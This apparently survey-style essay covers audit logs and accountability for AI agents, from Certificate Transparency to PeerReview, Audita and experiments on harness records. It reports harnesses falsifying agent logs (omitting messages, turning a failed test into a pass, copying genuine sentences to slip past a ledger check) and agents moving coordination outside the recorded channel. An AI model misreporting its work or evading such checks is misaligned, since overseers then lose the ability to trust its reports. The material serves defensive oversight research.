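Certificate Transparency has caught serious misconduct. Treitz and Künnemann cite Symantec, a certificate authority whose unauthorised certificates turned up in the logs. But they also used a program that searches protocols for attacks, and found that the basic system works only if the logs are honest. A dishonest authority and a dishonest log can together deceive a browser. The log promises to include a false certificate, then shows monitors a version without it. No major browser asks the log for an inclusion proof, because the request would reveal which sites a person visits and slow down browsing. Even if one did, the log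 could show the browser one tree and the monitor another.

Treitz and Künnemann then tested two additions. One was gossip, in which browsers send checkpoints to an honest monitor. The monitor can then identify a log that shows different histories, but it can't determine whether the hidden certificate was false, because a checkpoint doesn't contain the certificate. Similarly, A's two checkpoints prove that A is faulty but don't show whether it paid 9,000 or 900.

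With Google's auditing service, browsers send in the certificates along with the promises, and an honest monitor can then identify both the dishonest authority and the dishonest log. Chrome audits only a random selection from users who opted in, however. If each false certificate has a chance $p$ of an audit, and an attacker uses $n$ of them, the chance of detection is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 1 per cent, an attacker who uses 100 false certificates is caught about 63 per cent of the time, but one who uses a single false certificate against a single victim is caught 1 per cent of the time. The most widely used transparency system in the world therefore still has little protection against a targeted split view, and relies mostly on browsers choosing their seven or eight trusted logs well.

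### The failure of Yeti 2022

Outside monitoring found a fault in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. Ayer (2021), who runs the monitor that found it, gives a first-hand account in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*. The monitor, Cert Spotter, downloads the entries of public logs and recomputes their roots. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, it raised an alert because the root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022 did not match the one DigiCert had signed for that length.

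Ayer reported the problem to the mailing list used by log operators and browser makers, and traced it to entry 65,562,066. The hash of the certificate at that position was not in the tree. DigiCert replied that the entry had shifted by one bit before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree. Ayer suggested that the most likely explanation was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray. The single flipped bit is good evidence for an accident, because editing the certificate would have changed about half of the 256 bits in its hash.

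DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed a certificate that hashes to the damaged value, which nobody knows how to find. It also could not sign a corrected root for the same length, because monitors already had the first one and would have held two contradictory checkpoints. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had survived a similar mismatch because its tree was right and only the entries the server returned were wrong. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that Google's own monitoring had detected the fault on the same day and that no evidence showed DigiCert was to blame. Chrome retired the log on 21 July. Websites kept working because their certificates also carried promises from other logs.

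The DigiCert incident shows that several outsiders were recomputing a log of 65 million entries closely enough to notice one wrong bit, and that the operator could not quietly replace a root it had published. It does not show that outsiders can detect something a node could not, because DigiCert had all the data it needed to find the mismatch itself. Others could act on the fault without first deciding whether to trust DigiCert's account of it.

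*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, the slides for a 2025 talk by Ayer, counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent checkpoints. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another botched a database recovery, and another connected a test log to the storage of the real ones. None of the causes Ayer lists is a dishonest operator, although a successful split view would go undetected and so would not be counted. Agents can also produce contradictory checkpoints by accident. If A crashes after entry 6, restores a backup from entry 4 and carries on, it will sign a second, different checkpoint for length 5.

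### Public witnesses in 2026

A log operator can write all the software for cosigning but needs other people to run the witnesses, which Valsorda called "the part that you can't build alone" at a conference summarised in Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025). The Witness Network now makes witnesses easier to find. It collects public witnesses and keeps an open list of logs, which the witnesses use to configure themselves. Valsorda added the key directory to the list and chose three of the witnesses that picked it up, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation. A checkpoint needs cosignatures from any two of the three.

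Geomys also runs the directory, which weakens this policy. A dishonest Geomys could get TrustFabric to cosign one history and Mullvad another, then cosign both itself. Each history would have two valid cosignatures, though neither outside witness had done anything wrong. If all three witnesses were outsiders, any two validly cosigned checkpoints would share at least one of them, and that witness would have to be dishonest for the attack to work. A's operator could do the same with its own witness, which is a good reason to call such a witness a replica, as Mih does.

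Much of the public witness infrastructure is still being tested. In the spring of 2026, Google listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last step before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing and a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that its witness has decent odds of encountering bugs and runs on the same machine as the organisation's production certificate logs. An older project placed 15 dedicated hardware witnesses, called ArmoredWitness, with custodians around the world, but Transparency.dev acknowledges that TrustFabric operates all of them, so they count as one for reputation purposes.

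Sigsum, a log for signatures on software and other files, includes witnesses' cosignatures in its ordinary proofs of logging. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains how each verifier uses a policy that lists the accepted witnesses and how many of them must cosign. Sigsum's own deployment tools can now fetch the list of logs to witness from the Witness Network.

Sigstore, a widely used service for signing software, has been slower to add witnessing. Its April 2025 announcement of version 2 of its log, Rekor, listed built-in witnessing as still to be implemented, and *Rekor v2 GA* still described it as a future benefit that October. Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future because version 2 would require changes to the software people use to sign.

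The web may adopt cosigning another way, through a new certificate design. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, builds public logging into the certificate itself, partly because quantum-resistant signatures are too large for the present arrangement. Chrome intends to use this design for quantum-resistant certificates. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that applications for test cosigners would open in July 2026, but only to organisations that already run certificate authorities or logs in Chrome's programme.

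Public witnesses do not need to understand a log's entries, so they could serve AI agents too, but their capacity is limited. Valsorda registered the key directory for at most 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. An agent with the same allowance would leave each payment open to rewriting for up to a minute. IPng's testing witness accepts ten requests a second, enough for 600 agents that each make one request a minute. A firm with thousands of agents would have to combine their logs before requesting a cosignature, or find witnesses among the nodes its agents already deal with.

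## How do the nodes of a network audit one another?

Public witnesses never read the entries of the logs they cosign. Nodes that communicate with each other can check more, because they already have each other's messages and may run the same software. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which every node keeps a log and a few other nodes regularly audit it.

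In *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, Maniatis and Baker describe the kind of dispute such a system has to settle, in which one machine agrees to store another's data and later denies having it. The requesting machine can make a convincing accusation only if it can show both the agreement and the denial. Neither machine's own log is good enough evidence, so they had each machine publish commitments to its log from time to time. PeerReview attaches a commitment to every message.

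### A commitment with every message

Suppose A pays B's firm by sending B a signed transfer order for 9,000. Under PeerReview, the exchange works as follows:

1. A writes the order into its log as entry 4 and computes $h_4$.
2. A sends B the order, together with $h_3$, the number 4 and A's signature on the pair $(4, h_4)$.
3. B computes $h_4$ from $h_3$ and the order it received. If A's signature doesn't match the result, B discards the order.
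4. B records the order in its own log, along with A's signed pair, and returns an acknowledgement that commits B's log in the same way.
5. A and B each forward the other's signed pair to the other's witnesses.

The signed pair, which the paper calls an authenticator, is a checkpoint of A's hash chain. A sends it with the message, so if A left the order out of its log or logged it as 900, B would compute a different hash and discard the order. Unlike an ordinary checkpoint, an authenticator therefore protects against payments that A never logged, at least when both nodes use the protocol. B can't invent an order from A either, because B's log entry for it would need A's signature.

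### What the witnesses check

In PeerReview, each node has a set of other nodes as its witnesses. From time to time, a witness of node A takes the earliest and latest of A's checkpoints that it has received and asks A for every log entry in between. The hash chain through those entries must contain every other checkpoint of A's that the witness holds. If A keeps one log for node B and another for node E, it can't produce a single chain that matches both logs.

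C also looks in A's log for checkpoints that A received from other nodes and sends them to those nodes' witnesses. Otherwise, A could protect a dishonest partner by accepting its messages and withholding the partner's checkpoints.

C then replays the log. It starts a copy of A's program from a recent snapshot of A's state, feeds it the inputs recorded in the log, and compares the outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference shows that A did not run the program it was supposed to. Nobody has to write a formal description of correct behaviour, because the program itself serves as one. Suppose A's program refuses payments above 1,000, but A sent and logged an order for 9,000. The replay will not produce that order, so C can prove that A broke the rule. A hash check would not reveal the violation, because A logged the payment honestly.

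Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it themselves. In one test on the email service, three nodes accepted an object for storage and then denied having it. PeerReview exposed them after their first wrong answer, even though the node that had given them the object and the node that looked for it were never online at the same time.

### What happens if A drops entry 4

Suppose A's operator deletes the payment after B has accepted it. The delivery date then becomes entry 4, with a new hash $g_4$. B has already sent C the pair $(4, h_4)$ with A's signature, and C now asks for the log.

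If A sends the shortened log, C has proof that A is faulty, because two statements signed by A give different hashes for entry 4. If A sends the original log, the payment is still in it. A's only other choice is not to answer.

B can also prove that the deleted entry was a payment of 9,000, because it has the order and $h_3$, which together hash to the $h_4$ that A signed. A witness that holds only an old checkpoint can show only that something changed.

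### Exposed or only suspected

PeerReview distinguishes nodes that have been proved faulty from nodes that have failed to respond. C exposes A if it holds proof, either two signed statements that contradict each other or a signed log that fails the replay. C suspects A if A has not answered a valid request for log entries or has not acknowledged a message. Other nodes may be unable to tell a slow network from a refusal, so a missing response never counts as proof.

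A remains under suspicion until it answers. Meanwhile, correct nodes (those that are not faulty) can refuse to deal with it, which discourages silence. In the video-streaming test, a client that forwarded nothing was soon cut off. Another client, which forwarded data only when its witnesses demanded it, still received most of the video but had to send more traffic than an honest client.

Exposure is permanent because the proof can be checked without the rest of the log. A suspicion may lapse if nodes discard old entries, so the paper recommends keeping them for months.

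### The two guarantees

The guarantee about detection, called completeness, covers two kinds of fault:

- A node is detectably faulty if it sends a message that its program could not have sent, or messages that commit it to contradictory histories. Those messages must also have affected a correct node, directly or through a chain of other messages. Eventually, every correct node will expose or permanently suspect either the faulty node or a faulty accomplice that handled the consequences.
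- A node is detectably ignorant if it never accepts a message that a correct node sent it. Eventually, every correct node will suspect it permanently.

Completeness assumes that each node or at least one of its witnesses is correct. Accuracy, the guarantee that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever, does not need this assumption.

Witnesses can't prove a correct node faulty, even if they all lie, because every proof needs the accused node's own signature. A correct node never signs two different entries with the same number. Its program is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs, and an honest log always passes the replay. It can also answer any valid request by sending the entries or accepting the message now. This protection depends on the node keeping its signing key secret. A node that accidentally reuses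 an entry number after restoring an old backup will still be exposed permanently.

"Eventually" means that there is no fixed deadline, though more frequent audits shorten the wait. In the tests, witnesses audited every ten seconds.

Peer audits can't detect some faults. If A and B agree to hide a payment and it never affects a correct node, nobody else has evidence of it. Witnesses also can't tell whether an input from outside the network was true. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Exposing a faulty node does little good if it can return under a new name, so PeerReview requires each key to belong to a fixed identity. Reid and colleagues likewise treat shared identity infrastructure as a foundation for systems of agents from several organisations.

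### What it costs

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the costs on 2007 hardware:

| Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average round trip of an empty request on a local network | 0.08 ms | 1.62 ms |
| File server's throughput, two witnesses per node | full | about one third |
| Average traffic per email node, five witnesses per node | 18.0 kilobits a second | 80.5 kilobits a second |

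Signatures caused most of the added delay, which would hardly matter over the internet. Throughput fell to a third because each server did its own work and replayed that of two others. With $w$ witnesses per node, the expected throughput is $1/(w+1)$ of the original. Servers could avoid almost all of this loss during short bursts by postponing audits until they were less busy.

Traffic grows faster than $w$, the number of witnesses per node. Audit traffic rises in proportion to $w$, but checkpoint-forwarding traffic rises with $w^2$, because each of one node's witnesses may have to send messages to each of another's. If up to a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, a firm guarantee requires each node to have a tenth of the network as its witnesses, so that the node and its witnesses together outnumber the nodes that may be faulty. The paper estimated that home broadband connections of the time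 could support 13 witnesses per node, and so a network of about 130 nodes.

Larger networks become practical if their members accept a small chance of missing a fault. If a tenth of 10,000 nodes are faulty and each node has ten randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. The witnesses can also forward only a random sample of checkpoints. With both changes, the email service could grow to more than 10,000 nodes.

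Some of PeerReview's overhead comes from being designed to work with almost any program. In *CFT-Forensics*, Tang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) designed a narrower system for protocols that keep copies of a database in step. They calculated that it needs 58 per cent less communication than PeerReview when copying log entries, even with PeerReview's mutual audits turned off. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PeerReview on a trusted network card that prevents a node from making conflicting statements.

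For AI agents, a millisecond for signatures is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. Replay adds much more work because, with two witnesses per agent, the network would run every model call three times, and repeating a call may not be a useful check.

### When the node runs a language model

Ordinary programs often aren't deterministic, but engineers can usually make them so. They can store a random number generator's starting value, or seed, in the snapshot, and log the time of each event and the order in which parallel jobs finish. PeerReview's designers needed a 467-line patch to make a Linux file system replayable. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues moved the recording into the simulated computer that runs the program, so auditors could check programs without modifying them.

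If a node shares its random seed with a witness, the witness can predict the node's future random choices. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solved this with a generator that lets the node prove its past values were correct while keeping future values unpredictable.

Language models are harder to replay. They usually choose each piece of text by a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Logging the random seed helps only if the witness has the same model, and even then it may not be enough. In *Audita*, a system for finding out which agents caused an accident, Du and Chen (2026) point out that a server handling several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors and can change the reply. For exact replays, they therefore fix the model, seeds and tool versions, and run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle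 server. Few busy commercial services would meet these conditions.

If A calls a model hosted by another company, C has no copy of the model and no control over how the company runs it. C can ask the same question again, but a different answer doesn't prove that A was dishonest. Suppose A logged a reply ordering a payment of 9,000, and the model gives that reply in only one replay out of 200. A may have forged the reply or may have been unlucky. If C treated every mismatch as proof, it would expose honest agents, and PeerReview's accuracy guarantee would fail.

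One partial solution is to log the model's reply as an input and replay only the harness. PeerReview allows this because designers can choose which parts of a node to replay. C could check that the harness followed the reply and enforced the payment limit, without running a model. But C would have to trust A's record of the reply, as with the weather station. A's operator could write "pay 9,000" into the log and claim the model produced it, unless the model's provider had signed the real reply.

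Privacy is another obstacle, because witnesses have to read what they replay. PeerReview advises keeping secret keys and private text out of the part witnesses can see, and the email service it describes did so. An agent's prompts and replies may contain its firm's negotiating position, and its witnesses may work for the firm's competitors.

Statistical replay avoids the need for an exact match but takes many runs. For hosted models, Du and Chen rerun an incident $n$ times as it happened and $n$ times with the suspected cause removed. They blame that cause only if removing it lowers the observed frequency of harm by a chosen minimum plus a margin of $2\varepsilon$, where

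$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false finding. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and 100 runs of each version, the margin is about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each, it is still about 9. The system also reports how closely the agents' actions in the replays match the recorded ones, because the hosted model may have changed since the incident.

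### Judging conduct instead of replaying it

Audita also offers a way to judge an agent without a reference program. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect each message should have. Recipients acknowledge delivery, and a recorder seals the messages in Merkle trees. If several organisations are involved, they can jointly sign each sealed batch so that none can rewrite it alone.

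When something goes wrong, Audita asks four questions taken from the law of negligence. For A's payment, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Duty: what was A required to do? | Pay no more than 1,000 at a time |
| Breach: did A violate that duty? | Yes, it signed an order for 9,000 |
| Causation: did the violation make a difference? | Yes, without the order the money would not have moved |
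| Harm: what did it cost? | 8,000 more than A was allowed to spend |

The duties must be rules that an auditor can apply to an agent's own verified messages and the verified inputs it acted on. C can therefore establish the breach without knowing why the model chose 9,000. Determining causation still requires a replay. If either of two messages alone would have caused the harm, Audita assigns each a responsibility of one half.

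Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties. PeerReview protects correct nodes in a similar way. But Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no rule of this kind can both clear every compliant agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Audita clears an agent that follows all its rules but still orders the wrong part. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it makes Audita much less useful than PeerReview for detecting malfunctioning nodes.

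In tests on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. The comparison favours Audita because the correct answers were defined using the same ideas of duty and shared responsibility that Audita uses. Without the duty rules, its error was 0.408. In another test, changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases, so whoever writes the duties strongly influences the result. On 184 ordinary logs that could not be replayed, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent about as often as the weaker language-model judges.

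The evidence for signing the record is stronger. Du and Chen inserted the same forged messages into a signed record and an unsigned copy. The forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials on the unsigned copy but changed no verdict on the signed one. These tests used simulated accidents. Audita can also detect only what passes through the recorded channel, and when agents moved 31 per cent of their coordination outside it, some of the responsibility could no longer be traced.

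### Why a link needs two signatures

An attacker with a valid key can still make an innocent agent look involved. The attacker, E, can wait for a harmless message from an innocent agent, A, then send a harmful command and list A's message as the reason for it. Only E signs that link. This attack and a related one made an innocent agent count as a full cause in all 600 of Du and Chen's simulated incidents, although Audita never classified it as culpable.

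*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines the same weakness in records of delegation, where agent A gives a task to agent B. In a simple design, B's record contains a hash of A's record, and only B's firm signs it. Someone who steals that firm's key can hash any of A's records they have seen and sign a claim that A gave B the task. The hash and signature would both be valid, even though A never agreed to the delegation.

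Liu and Yu's alternative requires both firms to sign the same statement, which contains the hash of the parent's record and the full content of the child's. Neither signature can then be reused for another task. With A as the parent and B as the child, the two designs compare as follows:

| Stolen key | Attempted forgery | Only the child signs | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Claim that A delegated a task to B | accepted | rejected |
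| A's | Change A's record after B has referred to it | rejected | rejected |
| Both | Invent a delegation from A to B | accepted | accepted |

The second signature adds little time. In a test with a small language model, a task took 813 milliseconds on average with both signatures and 771 with no evidence. With only the child's signature it took 826, so 30 tasks per design were too few to measure any difference between one signature and two. The practical drawback is that A's firm must be online when the delegation happens, because the delegation fails without its signature.

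PeerReview follows the same principle for messages, since the sender commits to having sent a message and the receiver to having received it. Many newer receipt formats for agents do not, and a receipt signed only on the agent's side is still that side's own account of what happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes several formats in which the agent, its platform or a proxy run by its operator signs the receipt, and one in which the server that provides a tool also signs its response with its own key.

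Countersignatures also have to be compulsory. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests receipts that link the receiving organisation's admission of a message to that message and the policy it was admitted under. The verifier rejected all 700 validly signed messages and receipts that the testers had altered to break those links. But when the policy made receipts optional, the verifier accepted 100 bundles that were missing a receipt. PeerReview handles missing acknowledgements better, because the receiver's witnesses request the acknowledgement and suspect the receiver until it answers. Even a compulsory receipt from B would show only that B had admitted A's order, and B's firm would still have to check its bank account to see whether the 9,000 had arrived.

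## Can an outside check show that a log is complete and true?

Suppose B's firm finds the 9,000 payment on its bank statement, but A's harness never logged it. A's log still passes every check, including those against the checkpoints that C and D hold. PeerReview's message commitments prevent this for orders sent between its own nodes, but a bank transfer can be made without such an order.

Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot solve this problem. Signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints that cover only the entries A chose are not enough to support an auditor's claim that all of A's actions followed a rule.

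### Two histories behind one log

The proof uses a simple model. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes and signs its own records, and it can omit actions it took but never logs actions it did not take. Independent writers, such as another team's mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditor reads some of these records and judges a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditor's method is sound if it never judges a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

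For example, an auditor might need to check the claim that A never paid more than 1,000 at a time in March, using only A's log and the checkpoints that C and D hold.

1. In one possible history, A makes the small payment in entry 3 and no other. Its log has five entries, and the claim is true.
2. In another, A also pays 9,000 and its harness never logs it. The log has the same five entries, but the claim is false.
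3. C and D received checkpoints of those five entries in both histories, so the checkpoints are identical too.
4. The auditor therefore has the same evidence in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the 9,000, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one without it. The only sound verdict is "undecidable".

The same argument works whenever A could have broken the rule once more without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

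Real harnesses can break the model's assumption that every logged event happened. For example, a harness that writes 900 when A paid 9,000 has logged a payment that never happened. Dropping the assumption doesn't help the auditor support the claim, because it adds histories to rule out. It also makes the claim harder to contradict, because an entry in A's own log would no longer prove that A did what the entry describes.

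The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it is useful because designers often present tamper-evident logs as audit trails. *Agent Flight Recorder* shows how the two differ. It tested edits, deletions and reorderings at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, as well as forked copies. The full system, which publishes its hashes on a blockchain, detected every change, but it can't detect an action that bypasses its gateway. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which describes a format for session logs, calls for a log as complete as the harness can make it, so completeness depends on the harness.

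### One record can refute the claim

One line in B's bank statement shows a payment of more than 1,000. If the statement is accurate and identifies A as the payer, that line disproves the claim, whatever other records show. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that rules out any unlogged payment above the limit. The full statement of an account could provide this, but only if all of A's payments must go through that account.

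Zhao's constructed case of the unlogged email shows how this works in practice. The firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The auditor has the agent's log, the mail gateway's delivery log and the approvals recorded by an authorization server, the system that issues permissions. Four emails lead to different findings:

| What the records show | Finding for that email |
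|---|---|
| All three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved the email before the agent sent it | It complied |
| The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | It broke the rule, which refutes the firm's claim |
| No approval survives, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered an email that the agent's signed log lacks | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

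The compliant email alone does not establish the firm's claim, because the auditor would still have to match every other delivery that month in the same way.

As with the unexplained email, someone other than the agent might have acted in A's case. B's bank statement might name only A's firm as the payer, so an employee could have made the transfer. To refute the claim about A, B's firm needs evidence that ties the payment to A itself, such as an order signed with A's key.

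Suppose A's firm allows larger payments if a manager approves them, and A's log contains an approval for the 9,000. B's statement confirms the payment but not the approval. Zhao proves that an auditor can't support a claim of human approval unless an independent record shows both the approval and the details it covered, here the amount and the payee. Even then, the record wouldn't show what the manager understood.

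An independent record must also contain the right information. Nian and colleagues distinguish between a log that mentions an action and one that records enough to reconstruct it. For example, a log might list a database query but omit what the agent asked for and what came back. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it has.

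Financial auditors apply this principle. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. A second record may also make people more honest. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report their wages, which employers also report to the tax authority, with 99 per cent accuracy. For income that third parties report little or not at all, the misreporting rate is about 55 per cent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also finds that accuracy closely follows third-party reporting. However, employers also withhold tax from wages, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the second record.

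### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Zhao's emails are invented for teaching, so they can't show how often real records go wrong or whether anyone would notice. Dai and colleagues tested both. They audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider can check without trusting its writer. For the audit, a language model read each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit, but not this finding.

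The researchers ran five of the harnesses twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for 140 runs in all. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs.

They then copied 115 of the resulting records and made one change to each copy. They removed a message, altered one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one that never existed. They improved the method over five rounds until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. A model from another company still could, but it chose correctly only 61 per cent of the time.

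Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged the records one at a time:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records. Claude did best among the readers with few false alarms but still missed half the alterations.

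With the record, the same models named the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent from the final code alone. An agent's log can therefore be very useful even to an investigator who cannot check it.

The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Claude labelled 87 per cent of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but only 69 per cent qualified under a mechanical rule. For Gemini, the figures were 96 and 41 per cent. Even the mechanical rule was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness itself had filed.

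Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers went back to the runs in which they had made aider falsify its own record and asked two models directly whether each record was faithful. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often than incomplete ones.

Claude and DeepSeek both did better with an invented sentence claiming that all the tests had passed. Claude detected it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, probably because the records contained no test output to support it. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's report every time.

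A stronger model would probably detect more of the clumsy changes to a log. But if removing a message leaves a record that an honest run could also have produced, even a stronger model can't distinguish the two cases from the record alone.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these two points. One recorder logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program the harness starts and every file it changes. Together they write a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot alter, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest entry.

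The researchers compared the ledger with the harness's record. A message found only in the ledger points to an omission from the record. They also searched for messages found only in the record, which point to an invention or a rewrite, and called this search the reverse check. The basic mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each harness's format. The recorder added about a millisecond to a model call.

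This comparison found all 28 falsehoods in the aider runs, where the harness's own hash chain had found none. The researchers then tried it on altered records from all five harnesses:

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured, because the check could see the originals |
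| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after more exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result of 64 out of 66 is the best evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule before any of those records existed. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these had real gaps where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Of the 365 unaltered records from all three models, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

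The check raised no false alarms in 140 records, but this could mean that it is too lax. To test this, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 2 per cent, and possibly higher, because the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks.

The total of 52 out of 56 includes 5 omissions that the planned scoring program missed because it could not properly read one harness's database export. The program found only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions, and the researchers found all 8 after decoding the export. Without the decoding, the total would have been 47.

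### False alarms and copied sentences

The check initially did much worse on the DeepSeek runs. It needs exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write but that never passes through the model, such as the output of the last tool in a run. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, about a third. At that rate, if one record in ten were altered, roughly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

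The researchers brought the number down to 1 by adding exemptions after they had read the records. The GPT-5.5 runs show that the finished rules also work on new records from the same harnesses. An auditor with an unfamiliar harness would probably still have to work out what to exempt.

Exemptions also let a dishonest harness hide changes. One of the two alterations missed in the 66 replaced "failed" with "passed" in the final tool output, which the rules exempted.

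The researchers also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false message to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts to add new text failed. In the other 35, the model copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and the committed check passed every one because it tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger, not how many times it appeared. A's harness could likewise repeat a genuine entry for a payment of 300 and make it look as though A had paid a supplier twice.

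A stricter version of the check generally lets each message in the ledger account for only one message in the record. It stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the change. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original check had flagged none.

### What the ledger cannot show

The model side of the ledger shows the messages between the harness and the model, which may contain false information. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false result also appeared in the model's messages in the ledger, so comparing messages would have found no disagreement.

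The other recorder's log exposed the false result because it included the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. This worked in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. But an exit code doesn't show what the program printed, so if a harness changed some other detail in the last tool output of a run, neither recorder would show it. The reverse check also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes.

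The ledger protects against the harness but not against the operator, who owns the database and can remove the setting that forbids changes. Public timestamps help only against later edits, since an operator who falsifies the ledger during the run will get timestamps with the right dates. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the operator is honest. That is reasonable if A's firm is investigating its own harness, but the ledger is little use to B's firm in a dispute with A's operator, who would supply both of the records being compared.

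The model provider can help check a log because it may keep its own copy of every call. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, the provider had copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and using the copies instead of the ledger led to the same findings. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and those also matched.

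The researchers fetched these copies within 24 hours of the calls. B's firm might need them months later, and it would have to get them directly from the provider, because A's operator could alter any copies it passed along. The copies also cover only the model's side of the run. They could show that the model's output instructed A to pay 9,000, but not that the money moved, and they would not reveal whether the harness had given the model false information.

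All the experiments used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, with a single operator and no second organisation. They show that comparing two records works far better than reading one, but they don't test whether firms in a dispute would hand over their records.

### Who has another record of what A did?

Whether anyone can check an entry in A's log depends on what A did:

| What A did | Who outside A's firm may have a record | What that record leaves open |
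|---|---|---|
| Paid 9,000 to B's firm | B's firm and the banks | Whether a manager approved the payment |
| Asked a hosted model how much to pay | The model's provider | Whether A followed the reply |
| Changed its payment limit in a local settings file | Nobody | Whether the change happened at all |

B's record is enough to show that A's log is missing the 9,000. It doesn't cover A's payments to other firms, so B can't use it to show that the rest of the log is complete. If A's firm disputes the payment, a bank's record would be more convincing than B's own books, because B's firm also has an interest in the outcome.

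An outside check can cover all of A's payments only if A cannot pay without leaving a record elsewhere. Zhao advises operators to route important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, have that component keep its own record, and routinely compare that record with the agent's log.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate program holds the keys that the agent needs to use outside services, and signs and records each request. If A's bank accepted only requests signed by this program, A could not pay without creating an entry. The program also includes the latest hash of its record in each request, so every service that A uses receives a commitment to the record so far.

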